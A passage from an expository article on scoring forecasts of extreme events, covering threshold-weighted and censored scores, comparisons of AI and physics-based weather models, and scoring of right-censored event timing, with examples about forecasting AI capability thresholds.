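Lerch and colleagues also varied the amount of noise while keeping the overall distribution of Y the same. The extremist wins on the top 5% of cases when there is plenty of noise, but loses there when the signal is strong, and the ranking then matches the one over all cases. They conclude that the dilemma arises when predictability is weak.

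That is right for this extremist, but milder exaggeration can improve the score even with much less noise. For squared error on the top 5%, adding 2.5 scores better than forecasting honestly only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance, and the two thirds in the main simulation is not far above that. If noise made up only 10%, adding 2.5 would make the score much worse even on the extreme cases, but adding 0.2 would still improve it. The best amount to add shrinks in proportion to the noise and reaches zero only when there is no noise. Similarly, the yes/no formula leaves beliefs of 0% and 100% unchanged but changes everything in between.

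Forecasts of whether AI systems will cross a dangerous threshold next year are probably fairly noisy. Informed people give very different probabilities, few of them close to 0% or 100%.

### Grouping by forecast and grouping by outcome

It is still reasonable to want to know how a forecaster does when the stakes are high. To measure this, Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened.

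In every such group, a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions should match the outcomes on average. For example, about 2% of the questions she put at 2% should resolve Yes. In the simulation, outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster says 1, but they average 0.5 when the extremist says 3, which reveals his exaggeration. A user with his whole record could correct it by subtracting 2.5 from each of his forecasts, which would make them match the perfect forecaster's.

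Grouping forecasts by outcome doesn't allow such a test. If she said 2% on 1,000 questions and 20 of the events happened, her forecasts matched the overall rate, but those 20 look like failures when judged alone. We can't say what her average forecast on those 20 should have been without knowing how predictable the events were, which is usually the thing in dispute.

Grouping cases by forecast is safe for checking calibration across all the groups, but less safe for choosing which cases count in a contest between forecasters. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows this with an invented weather agency. The agency runs a cheap automated rainfall system, A, and an expensive one, B, whose maintainers see A's forecast before they issue their own. The agency will shut B down unless it forecasts heavy rain (at least 20 mm in an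 hour) better than A, as measured by squared error.

If the agency counts only the hours when at least 20 mm fell, B's best forecast is the average rainfall expected if at least 20 mm falls, however unlikely that is. If it counts the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's maintainers can make an hour count by forecasting 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. Also counting the hours when heavy rain fell doesn't help, because they can then forecast 19.9 mm in the remaining hours in case heavy rain falls. If the agency counts only the hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B's maintainers can't influence which hours count, so they have no reason to hedge. But A's maintainers can then prevent any comparison by keeping every forecast just under 20 mm. So forecasters should not be able to decide which of their own cases count.

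The same difficulty arose in a comparison of weather models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all cases in 2020, but HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Selecting cases because a record occurred can favour a model that forecasts too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record. HRES still did better, although there were far fewer cases.

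The repeat is fairly convincing because neither model's developers were trying to win it. It also helps that HRES had its largest lead at short range, where weather is most predictable and the dilemma should be weakest. The finding that the AI models underpredicted heat records, and by more when the record was larger, is harder to interpret. The perfect forecaster in the simulation shows the same pattern, because her average shortfall is two thirds of the outcome. A growing shortfall therefore doesn't establish that the AI models have a real weakness, though they probably do, since weather two days ahead should be much less noisy than the simulation.

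### Praise and blame after a disaster

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists looked for economists who had predicted it. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines such as "Dr. Doom" in *The New York Times* and "He told us so" in *The Guardian*. Many readers took one correct prediction as a sign of superior judgment.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. One of their tests used *The Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly survey of about 50 economists. According to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists who best predicted the extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. The explanation in NYU Stern's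 *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* is that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, and so more likely to be right when something extreme happens. Three years of one survey is modest evidence, and a 20% difference from the average prediction is much less extreme than a financial crisis, but the result fits the theory.

After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in Italy, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial, as Lerch and colleagues describe it, for not warning the public. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. By November 2015 the scientists had been acquitted, while the official's sentence had been cut to two years but upheld. Earthquake forecasting is close to the worst case for judging forecasters by outcome, because a good forecast may multiply the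 usual probability a hundredfold and still leave it at 1%. So even an excellent forecaster will have given a low probability before nearly every major earthquake.

Suppose an AI system causes a disaster in a year when most specialists had put the chance at 2% and one commentator had put it at 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the commentator gains ln(0.9/0.02), or 3.8, on the specialists that year. But if he had also said 90% in earlier years, he lost ln(0.98/0.1), or 2.3, in each year without a disaster, so two such years are enough to put him behind. Another commentator had said 10% every year. She gains 1.6 on the specialists when the disaster happens and lost only 0.085 in each year without one, so she stays ahead unless 19 or more such years came first. Probably only she deserves praise, but people who looked only at the year of the disaster would rank him above her.

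Before praising someone for predicting an AI disaster, people should find out what else that person predicted and how often those events didn't happen. Someone with no other forecasts on record is hard to judge. With enough commentators, at least one will have predicted almost any disaster, so the reasons a forecaster gave beforehand may be better evidence of skill than a correct prediction.

Companies need to take the same care when they blame forecasters. If an AI company punishes its forecasters fifty times as severely for a missed disaster as for a false alarm, a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 2% has good reason to report about 51%. The managers gain nothing from the exaggeration, because if they fear a miss that much, they can act on an honest 2%.

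## Forecasts of US growth and inflation: what threshold-weighted scores can and cannot show

Giving a penalty extra weight based on what happened can lead a forecaster who believes 2% to say 51%. Organisers who care most about the worst outcomes can avoid this by attaching the extra weight to thresholds and publishing it before anyone forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan's threshold-weighted scores work this way, and honest reporting stays optimal under them. Statisticians disagree about whether the weights also help to identify the better forecaster.

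### Putting the weight on thresholds

Suppose the question is what mark an AI system will reach on a test of dangerous skills, and the organisers care about three rising marks. For each threshold k the forecaster reports a probability qₖ that the system will pass it. Write oₖ = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With weights wₖ that are zero or positive,

threshold-weighted Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − oₖ)²

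In this example, a forecaster believes the system will pass the three thresholds with probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and the organisers set the weights at 1, 2 and 10. The table compares her expected penalty when she reports those probabilities with her expected penalty when she doubles them.

| Threshold | Belief | Weight | Honest | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
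| Second | 0.05 | 2 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Third | 0.01 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | 0.284 | 0.300 |

The proof that honesty always wins takes one line. If her beliefs are pₖ, her expected penalty is

Σ wₖpₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σ wₖ(qₖ − pₖ)²

Her reports affect only the second sum, which is never negative and is zero when every qₖ equals pₖ. Expected penalties add up even though the thresholds are linked, since a system that passes the third has also passed the other two. This argument holds only if each weight is constant. If the organisers had instead multiplied the whole unweighted penalty by 2 when the system passed only the first two thresholds and by 10 when it passed all three, her best reports would have been about 20%, 16% and 9%.

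The weight of 10 has less effect than it seems to. Doubling worsens her score by 0.010 at the first threshold, 0.005 at the second and only 0.001 at the third. The weights would have to be 1, 4 and 100 for doubling to have the same effect at all three.

A yes/no question has only one threshold, so a fixed weight changes how much the question counts toward the total score but not how forecasters rank on it.

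When the forecaster gives a whole distribution F, the sum becomes an integral:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

This is the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS), which equals the ordinary CRPS when w(x) is 1 everywhere. If her belief is G, reporting F adds an expected penalty of ∫ w(x)(F(x) − G(x))² dx, so the twCRPS is proper for the same reason as the sum.

A threshold-weighted score isn't always strictly proper. A common choice is a weight of 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, which gives the same score to forecasts that differ only below the threshold. A forecaster whose median is a mark of 40 could report a median of 20 without changing her score, as long as she kept the same probabilities for marks above the threshold. Organisers who want to discourage this can give every mark at least a small weight.

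A threshold-weighted score still counts cases in which the outcome fell below the threshold, even when the weight there is zero. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, illustrate this with a normally distributed temperature forecast, with mean 41°C and standard deviation 1°C, at a place where the record is 40°C. With all the weight above the record, the twCRPS is about 1.45 if the temperature reaches 43°C. If the temperature stays at or below 40°C, the twCRPS is about 0.60, no matter how cold the day is, because the forecast gave an 84% chance to a record that didn't happen. The score therefore still penalizes false alarms, which a comparison restricted to disasters would leave out.

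### Weighted versions of the logarithmic score

In 2011, Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two weighted logarithmic scores, which are easiest to understand when the weight is 1 inside a region of interest and 0 outside it. Let f be the forecast density and P the forecast probability that the outcome will fall in the region.

conditional likelihood score = −ln(f(y)/P) if y is in the region, and 0 if not

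censored likelihood score = −ln f(y) if y is in the region, and −ln(1 − P) if not

Suppose the region is marks above 80. One forecaster gives it a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and both spread that probability evenly from 80 to 100.

| | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood, mark of 90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Conditional likelihood, mark below 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Censored likelihood, mark of 90 | 5.30 | 3.69 |
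| Censored likelihood, mark below 80 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The conditional score can't distinguish between the two forecasters, because it depends only on how they spread their probability within the region. The censored score adds the logarithmic score for the yes/no question of whether the mark will pass 80. For the forecaster who said 10%, this adds 2.30 to the 3.00. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes the same division into whether the outcome exceeds the threshold and by how much.

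It may seem odd that the conditional score is proper, since it counts only the cases that ended up in the region. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, prove a general result that explains it. When an organiser simply multiplies a proper score by an outcome weight, the forecaster's best report is her belief reweighted in the same way. The conditional score reweights her report before scoring it, so she gains nothing by doing so herself. (The terminology is unfortunate. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, calls scores of this kind "outcome-weighted", although they are proper and a score merely multiplied by an outcome weight generally isn't.)

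Holzmann and Klar call a weighted score strictly locally proper if it depends only on the forecast inside the region and only forecasts that are right throughout the region get the best expected score. The censored score meets this standard, but the conditional score is only "proportionally" locally proper, because a forecast can be wrong by a constant factor across the whole region and still get the best expected score.

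The twCRPS is strictly locally proper when the weight covers everything above a threshold, but not when it covers only a band, such as marks from 40 to 60. Within the band, F(x) includes the probability of marks below 40, so two forecasts with identical densities inside the band can get different scores.

De Punder and colleagues found a general method in which the evaluator gives every outcome outside the region the single label "elsewhere", then applies a strictly proper score to the relabelled forecast. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) uses this method and notes that the score is strictly proper only for the information that the relabelling preserves. Taggart and colleagues use a theorem from the same work to show that a twCRPS whose weights stop at a cut-off date is strictly locally proper.

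### The three simulated forecasters, rescored

Lerch and colleagues rescored their perfect, unconditional and extremist forecasters using two versions of these weighted scores. One uses a sharp weight that jumps from 0 to 1 at an outcome of 1.64, where the top 5% of outcomes begins. The other uses a smooth weight that rises from about 0.05 at an outcome of 0 to 0.5 at 1.64 and 0.95 at 3.28.

| | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
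|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharp weight** | | | |
| twCRPS | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |
| Conditional likelihood | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.164 | 0.204 | 2.205 |
| **Smooth weight** | | | |
| twCRPS | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.673 |
| Conditional likelihood | −0.043 | −0.028 | 0.379 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.298 | 0.345 | 1.625 |

The forecasters are back in the right order in all six comparisons. The extremist, who came first when Lerch and colleagues counted only the extreme outcomes, is last by a wide margin.

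But the gap between the other two forecasters is now much smaller. The unconditional forecaster's penalty was 24% higher than the perfect forecaster's under the ordinary CRPS, and is only about 6% higher under the twCRPS with the sharp weight. Only the perfect forecaster can see the signal in advance, and the sharp weight discards most of the evidence of that advantage.

### Four models of the US economy

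Lerch and colleagues then tried the scores on real forecasts of US growth and inflation, building on work by Clark and Ravazzolo. The forecasts covered the 106 quarters from the start of 1985 to the middle of 2011. In each quarter, the models used only the data available at the time to forecast that quarter and the one three quarters later, which the researchers count as one and four quarters ahead. Statisticians keep revising these figures, so the researchers used the second published estimate as the outcome.

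The simplest model predicted each series from its own recent values, with a constant amount of uncertainty. A second version let the coefficients and the size of the shocks drift over time. Two other models, one fixed and one drifting, predicted growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate together.

Extreme quarters were those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. Each condition held in about 10% of quarters, or roughly 11. Each table cell gives the score one quarter ahead, then four quarters ahead. The twCRPS column uses a sharp weight on the extreme range.

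| | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, extreme quarters only | twCRPS, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth** | | | |
| Single series, fixed | 0.330 / 0.359 | 0.654 / 0.870 | 0.062 / 0.068 |
| Single series, drifting | 0.292 / 0.329 | 0.659 / 0.970 | 0.052 / 0.062 |
| Joint, fixed | 0.385 / 0.402 | 0.827 / 0.924 | 0.062 / 0.062 |
| Joint, drifting | 0.359 / 0.420 | 0.798 / 0.978 | 0.059 / 0.080 |
| **Inflation** | | | |
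| Single series, fixed | 0.167 / 0.187 | 0.214 / 0.157 | 0.026 / 0.032 |
| Single series, drifting | 0.143 / 0.156 | 0.236 / 0.179 | 0.018 / 0.018 |
| Joint, fixed | 0.170 / 0.198 | 0.203 / 0.147 | 0.027 / 0.033 |
| Joint, drifting | 0.162 / 0.201 | 0.302 / 0.247 | 0.022 / 0.037 |

Over all quarters, the drifting single-series model had the best CRPS for both variables at both horizons, but it never came first on the extreme quarters alone. There, the fixed single-series model did best on growth and the fixed joint model on inflation, probably because the fixed models gave wider ranges, which scored better when something unusual happened. On the extreme quarters, all four models also looked better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe.

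The twCRPS mostly agreed with the ordinary CRPS. The drifting single-series model came first in three of the four comparisons in the table and tied in the other. With a smooth weight, it again came first in three and lost the fourth by 0.001.

Its advantage on inflation was larger in the tail. One quarter ahead, its twCRPS was 31% below that of the fixed single-series model, while its CRPS was 14% below. An organiser would hope for this kind of result from a weighted score, but it rests on about 11 high-inflation quarters, and the statistical tests generally gave weaker evidence of a difference in twCRPS than in CRPS.

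### The case against weighting

Lerch and colleagues think weaker evidence should be expected, based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose one of two forecast distributions is the true one. Among all tests with the same risk of a false positive, the most powerful, meaning the one most likely to detect a real difference, uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the whole set of outcomes. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic scores. A test based on weighted scores can't be more powerful, because weighting can only discard information.

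Threshold-weighted scores can need many more cases to tell two forecasts apart. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and a rival's forecast has the right shape but is centred 0.3 too low. The expected gap in score between the true forecast and the rival's reaches 1.645 standard errors after about 120 cases with the ordinary logarithmic score, but only after about 710 with the censored likelihood score on the top 5% of outcomes. Because the rival's forecasts are too low everywhere, ordinary outcomes reveal the error much sooner than extreme ones.

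In simulations by Diks and colleagues, the weighted scores detected the better forecast more often as the threshold moved further into the left tail, but the sample grew at the same time. The true distribution was normal, and the rival forecast had the same mean and variance but fatter tails. Diks and colleagues enlarged the sample to keep an average of five outcomes beyond the threshold, which takes about 32 cases with a threshold at −1 and about 220 at −2. When Lerch and colleagues used the same larger samples with the ordinary logarithmic score, it was competitive in two-sided tests. In one-sided tests with the most extreme thresholds, it had much more power than the weighted scores.

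In these simulations one of the forecasts was exactly right, the situation the lemma covers. Lerch and colleagues therefore ran another set of simulations, with 100 cases each, in which neither forecast was exactly right. They took a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that differed only above zero, and used one of them as the true distribution. One forecaster reported an equal mixture of the two and the other reported the wrong distribution, so the mixture was always the better forecast.

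As the threshold rose, the twCRPS and the censored score selected the mixture more often when the truth had the thin tail, but less often when the truth had the fat tail. In the fat-tailed case, they increasingly selected the thin-tailed forecast, which was wrong.

The explanation is the same as for the rival who says 1% and stays ahead until an event occurs. If no outcome passes the threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecast put above it, and the forecast that put less there scores better. With 100 independent cases and a 1% chance of passing the threshold in each, there is a 37% chance that none will pass. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this effect also explains the good results when the true distribution had a thin tail.

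This is a serious problem for forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities, where organisers most want to catch forecasts that give too little probability to extreme outcomes. That error is harder to detect when few or no outcomes cross a high threshold.

### When weighting does help

Holzmann and Klar reply that power to find any difference between forecasts is the wrong standard. Someone who cares only about large losses needs a forecast that is right about large losses, and one that is poor elsewhere may serve just as well. The hypothesis is then that a forecast is right above the threshold, whatever it gives below. Many distributions satisfy this hypothesis, so the simple form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma no longer applies. For this problem, they prove that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test among those based on scores that depend only on the region above the threshold,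 and no test of any kind has higher guaranteed power.

They also explain why the earlier simulations showed so little benefit. All the forecasts in Lerch and colleagues' simulations were correct for values below zero, so ignoring those values could not help. In the simulations by Diks and colleagues, the rival forecast was equally wrong in both tails.

So they simulated 100 cases from a normal distribution and compared a forecast whose left tail was too fat with one whose right tail was too fat. The errors cancelled in the unweighted scores, which favored the forecast with the correct right tail only about 2.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Scores weighted toward the right tail favored it much more often, although the conditional likelihood score lost this advantage at very high thresholds, where hardly any outcomes remained.

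This is a good argument for weighting when forecasts have offsetting strengths, but it doesn't answer the objection about fat tails. Holzmann and Klar's simulations all used a normal distribution as the truth, so the forecast with the correct tail always had the thinner tail, which is the favourable case.

They found offsetting errors in real data too. They compared two models of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns over 1,525 days, one with symmetric shocks and one with skewed shocks. The ordinary logarithmic score showed no clear difference between them (a test statistic of −0.39, where anything within about 2 of zero could easily be chance). The censored score favoured the skewed model for losses of at least 1%, with a statistic of 2.38, and the symmetric model for gains, with −1.93. The twCRPS favoured the same models, but its statistics of 1.38 and −1.67 were too small to be conclusive.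 Losses of at least 1% occurred on 30% of the days, which gave the study over 450 cases, more than anyone will have of AI systems crossing a dangerous threshold.

In another example, Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, compared rain forecasts from HRRR, a high-resolution physics-based model used in the United States, and a version of the AI model GraphCast over 32 months. For each weather station, they treated a model's values in the surrounding area as a forecast distribution. Over areas of similar size, HRRR had the better CRPS at every lead time up to 48 hours. When they put all the weight on rainfall above the local 99th percentile, HRRR was better only at short lead times. They also cite a 2024 study of temperature forecasts in which meteorologists and automated guidance did not differ significantly on ordinary squared error, but a threshold-weighted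 version showed that the meteorologists were better at forecasting extremes.

Allen seems right that weighted scores may have less power to distinguish two forecasts, but that the differences they do find are easier to interpret. For questions about AI, organisers could rank forecasters by the ordinary logarithmic score and publish a weighted score next to it. They should put little trust in the weighted score until several systems have passed the thresholds it emphasises.

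The choice of threshold can also decide which forecaster scores best. In a simulation by Taillardat and colleagues, a forecaster who exaggerated every expected value by half beat one who always gave the base-rate distribution when the threshold was below about the 96th percentile, and lost when it was higher. If forecasters could choose the threshold after seeing the results, each could pick one that made them the winner. Taillardat and colleagues cite several authors who would leave the choice to the people who use the forecasts, but note that most users of weather forecasts rely on experience and have no explicit costs to derive weights from.

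### What scores cannot reveal about tails

Even with unlimited data, an average score can't guarantee that a forecast has the right kind of tail. Taillardat and colleagues proved this for the weighted CRPS, and Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended it to every proper score.

Their argument uses mixtures. Suppose the true distribution of losses has a thin tail, and a forecaster reports a mixture of 99.9% the true distribution and 0.1% a distribution with a very fat tail. Far enough out, the fat tail dominates, so her forecast has the wrong kind of tail. If the fat-tailed distribution gives a 1 in 10 chance of a loss above some enormous amount, she reports a chance of about 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is practically zero. Yet her expected logarithmic score is at most about 0.001 worse than that of the true forecast. Her expected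 CRPS is worse by a millionth of the amount it would be if she reported the fat-tailed distribution alone. Using a share smaller than 0.1% makes both differences smaller, but her forecast still has a fat tail.

Asking forecasters directly for a property of the tail, such as the largest possible loss, doesn't help, because no scoring function can always give the honest answer the best expected score. Such a function would have to make 60 the uniquely best answer for someone who thinks the loss can't exceed 60, and 100 the uniquely best answer for someone who thinks it could reach 100. Suppose a third person gives the first view probability 1 − λ and the second probability λ. Their honest answer is 100 for any λ above zero. But their expected penalty for each answer is a weighted average of the other two people's, so when λ is small enough, 60 gets a better expected score than 100. Brehmer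 and Strokorb prove the same result for the standard measures of how quickly a tail thins out.

These results don't apply to forecasts of the probability of passing a stated threshold, however high, because the Brier and logarithmic scores both make honest reporting optimal there. Organisers can therefore ask how likely an AI system is to cause more than a billion dollars of damage and score the answers, but they can't properly score answers about how bad the damage could possibly get.

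Evaluators can also check tail calibration directly. They compare how often outcomes exceeded a high threshold with the frequency implied by the forecasts, and check whether the forecasts were also right about how far outcomes exceeded it. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can pass the ordinary calibration checks and still be miscalibrated in the tail. In its example, a forecaster reports an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it moved up or down by one unit at random. Her forecasts pass the usual check exactly, but if the true distribution is standard normal, she gives outcomes above 3 nearly five times their true probability on average. Good calibration in the tail doesn't guarantee good calibration overall either, according to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), which adds a penalty for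 tail miscalibration to the training of forecast models.

### Record-breaking weather in 2022

Van Velthoven and colleagues combined weighted scores with checks of this kind to test whether AI weather models can forecast conditions beyond the historical record. They compared four AI systems that produce a range of possible forecasts with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For every place on land except Antarctica, the twCRPS gave weight only to values beyond the monthly records set from 1979 to 2021. These thresholds came from earlier data, so the score stayed proper.

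Two days ahead, the four AI systems' twCRPS was 18% to 34% lower (better) than the European ensemble's for record heat and 34% to 41% lower for record cold. At ten days, it was only 2% to 10% lower for heat and 9% to 17% lower for cold. For wind at two days, three of the systems scored 16% to 19% better than the ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then moved the thresholds further out by twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly extremes. For forecasts of heat two days ahead, the AI systems' advantage grew to between 55% and 62%. Only 28 observations passed these thresholds, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave, so the result is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented heat than it looks.

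Most of the gain came from cases where the extreme heat did not occur. The European ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and those false alarms worsened its score. On the 28 observations of such heat, three of the four AI systems had a worse twCRPS than the European ensemble, and about 98% of the fourth system's improvement came from the other cases. Avoiding false alarms is a different skill from anticipating the extremes that do occur, and a single average score can't separate the two.

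The results for cold were more convincing. There were 203 observations at the equally distant thresholds, and all four AI systems did better on them. WeatherNext 2, for example, had an average twCRPS of 0.38°C, about half the European ensemble's 0.74°C.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues used the twCRPS to score models that issue a single number, including GraphCast and the physics-based HRES. They first used a statistical fit to turn each model's forecasts into distributions. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time in 2020, and the ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose. Because they fitted the distributions to the same data they scored, the result shows how informative the forecasts could be after correction. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts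 for Extremes?* (2026) points out that this correction also removes errors that the model itself introduces.

The results also depended on the dataset used as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues had defined the records and checked the forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the AI systems had trained. When they checked the same forecasts against the European Centre's own analysis, three of the four AI systems generally did worse than the European ensemble at the heat record itself, though most regained an advantage at more distant thresholds.

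## Flood timing forecasts in Australia: scoring "when" before the event has happened

People who live along the Hawkesbury River, on the north-western edge of Sydney, need to know whether and when the river will pass each flood level. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's forecasts for the river run seven days ahead, and the river usually stays below every flood level for all seven. Forecasts of when AI systems will cross a capability threshold also spread probability over many possible dates, some of them after the day when the organisers want to calculate scores.

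The missing information is an example of right-censoring, where we know only that an event had not happened by a certain date. In a 2026 paper on time-to-event forecasts, Taggart, Loveday and Louis of the Bureau showed how to score such cases without giving forecasters a reason to hedge. They mainly use the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS), applying the weight to dates instead of temperatures or losses.

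### Stopping the score at the cut-off

Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event happens by time s. Write t for the time when it happens and τ for the cut-off, which is the time of scoring. Then

twCRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds, taken from s = 0 to s = τ

For each s, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will it happen by time s?" On the scoring day, we know the answer for every s up to τ. If the event hasn't happened, all of those answers are No. The formula leaves out later questions, which nobody can answer yet.

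Suppose a forecast gives a 40% chance that a river will pass its moderate flood level at hour 48, and a 60% chance that it won't pass it within the 168 hours of the forecast. If the river stays below that level, the forecast is off by 0.4 for the last 120 hours, so the penalty is 0.4² × 120 = 19.2 hours. If the river passes the level at hour 72, the forecast is off by 0.4 for 24 hours and by 0.6 for the remaining 96, so the penalty is 0.4² × 24 + 0.6² × 96 = 38.4 hours. A forecast that gave no chance of flooding to that level would have a penalty of zero in the first case and 96 hours in the second.

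As with any twCRPS, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true beliefs wherever there is weight, which here means at every date before the cut-off. Her probabilities for later dates don't affect her score.

The method also allows for events that may never happen, in which case F(s) levels off below 100%. The score treats "never" and "after the cut-off" alike, so a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance by the cut-off doesn't have to divide the other 70% between the two. The ordinary CRPS doesn't allow for "never". If a forecaster gave it even a small chance and the event then happened, every later date would add a small penalty, and the total would be infinite.

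There is a logarithmic version too, which is the censored likelihood score with the dates before the cut-off as the region of interest.

### Five forecasters and 10,000 product failures

Taggart and colleagues tried several of these scores on their 10,000 simulated product failures, which come after six months on average. Each failure time has three random parts. Of the five forecasters, nicknamed Lucy, Muli, Hannah, Penny and Omar, Lucy knows none of these parts, Muli knows one, and the other three each know two. Hannah correctly thinks the last part averages one month, while Penny thinks it averages half a month and Omar thinks it averages three months. A fair score should put Hannah first.

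| | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, only failures in the first 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Survival-CRPS, cut-off at 2 months | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| twCRPS, cut-off at 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| twCRPS, cut-off at 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |

After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. If an evaluator scores only those products, Penny gets a better CRPS than Hannah (0.237 versus 0.315, where lower is better), even though the CRPS is a proper score and Hannah's forecasts are as good as anyone's could be.

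For example, take a product whose first two parts add up to three months. Hannah correctly expects it to last one more month on average. But the evaluator counts only products that fail within that month, and these last another 0.42 months on average. Penny's forecast of half a month is closer to 0.42 than Hannah's. Any evaluator who checks date forecasts only against events that have already happened will favour people who said "soon".

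Using the twCRPS with a six-month cut-off, Hannah is ahead again, with a score of 0.232 to Penny's 0.275. The later cut-off doesn't explain her lead, because she is also ahead at four months, with an expected twCRPS of about 0.075 to Penny's 0.090.

The second row of the table shows the Survival-CRPS, a published score that also fails. Avati and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for outcomes that may be right-censored. If the event hasn't happened by the cut-off, the score counts only dates up to the cut-off, as the twCRPS does. If it has happened, the score also counts every later date. A forecaster's probabilities for dates after the cut-off therefore matter only when the event has already happened, and then the right answer for all those dates is Yes. She does best by reporting her honest probabilities up to the cut-off and jumping to 100% just after it. Penny beats Hannah because Penny's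 forecasts climb to 100% faster. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Rindt and colleagues showed in 2022 that the Survival-CRPS need not be proper.

Medical researchers often score survival forecasts with a different measure, the concordance index. It is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher risk to the case that failed first, with ties counting as half, so a higher score is better. When Taggart and colleagues applied it to forecasts of failure within two months, Muli scored 0.646 and Hannah scored 0.547. Hannah correctly gave a risk of zero to most of the products, because she knew they would last longer than two months, but these equal risks counted as ties. The index depends only on the order of the risks, so Penny and Omar, who put the products in the same order as Hannah, also scored 0.547.

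Hannah has the best twCRPS at both cut-offs, but Omar beats Muli at six months and loses to him at twelve. Omar knows more about which products will survive the first few months, but he expects the survivors to last too long. His forecasts are more useful for decisions about the next six months and Muli's for decisions about later dates, so neither ranking is wrong.

### Why a median can be scored and a mean can't

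Forecasters often give one date instead of a whole distribution. If that date is a median, an evaluator can score it fairly at any cut-off. The evaluator changes any forecast or outcome date after the cut-off to the cut-off date, then takes the absolute error.

This works because the replacement keeps the dates in order. If a forecaster's median is 2031 and the cut-off is the end of 2028, her median becomes the end of 2028 whether she applies the replacement to her whole distribution or only to the median. The same is true of any other percentile, though the penalty has to treat early and late forecasts differently. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each month the forecast is too early and 0.1 for each month it is too late. Evaluators can also score an interval whose ends are percentiles, such as the 25th and the 75th.

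The mean does not have this property. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that an AI system will cross a threshold in exactly one year. The first puts the remaining 10% at 20 years and the second puts it at 60, so their mean times are 2.9 and 6.9 years. An evaluator who scores them after ten years will have seen either a crossing at one year or no crossing. Both forecasters gave those two results the same probabilities, so any answer has the same expected penalty for both of them, and no scoring formula can make 2.9 the best answer for one and 6.9 the best answer for the other. The mean is also infinite for any forecaster who gives some chance to "never".

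Organisers who ask for an "expected date" should therefore say that they want the median. The choice between mean and median can change how forecasters rank even when every event has happened. With no cut-off, Penny's means had a smaller absolute error than Hannah's (0.706 months against 0.729), but Hannah's medians had a smaller error than Penny's (0.686 against 0.754).

A fair score can still provide little information about which forecaster is better. Taggart and colleagues scored the 90th percentiles at a six-month cut-off, and in about 97% of cases Lucy's and Muli's forecasts both became "six months". Ten thousand cases were too few to separate them, though 500,000 were enough. Similarly, if no system has crossed an AI threshold by the end of 2028, a forecaster with a median of 2032 and another with a median of 2060 will both get a penalty of zero at that point. The evaluator would learn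 much more from their probabilities for several earlier dates.

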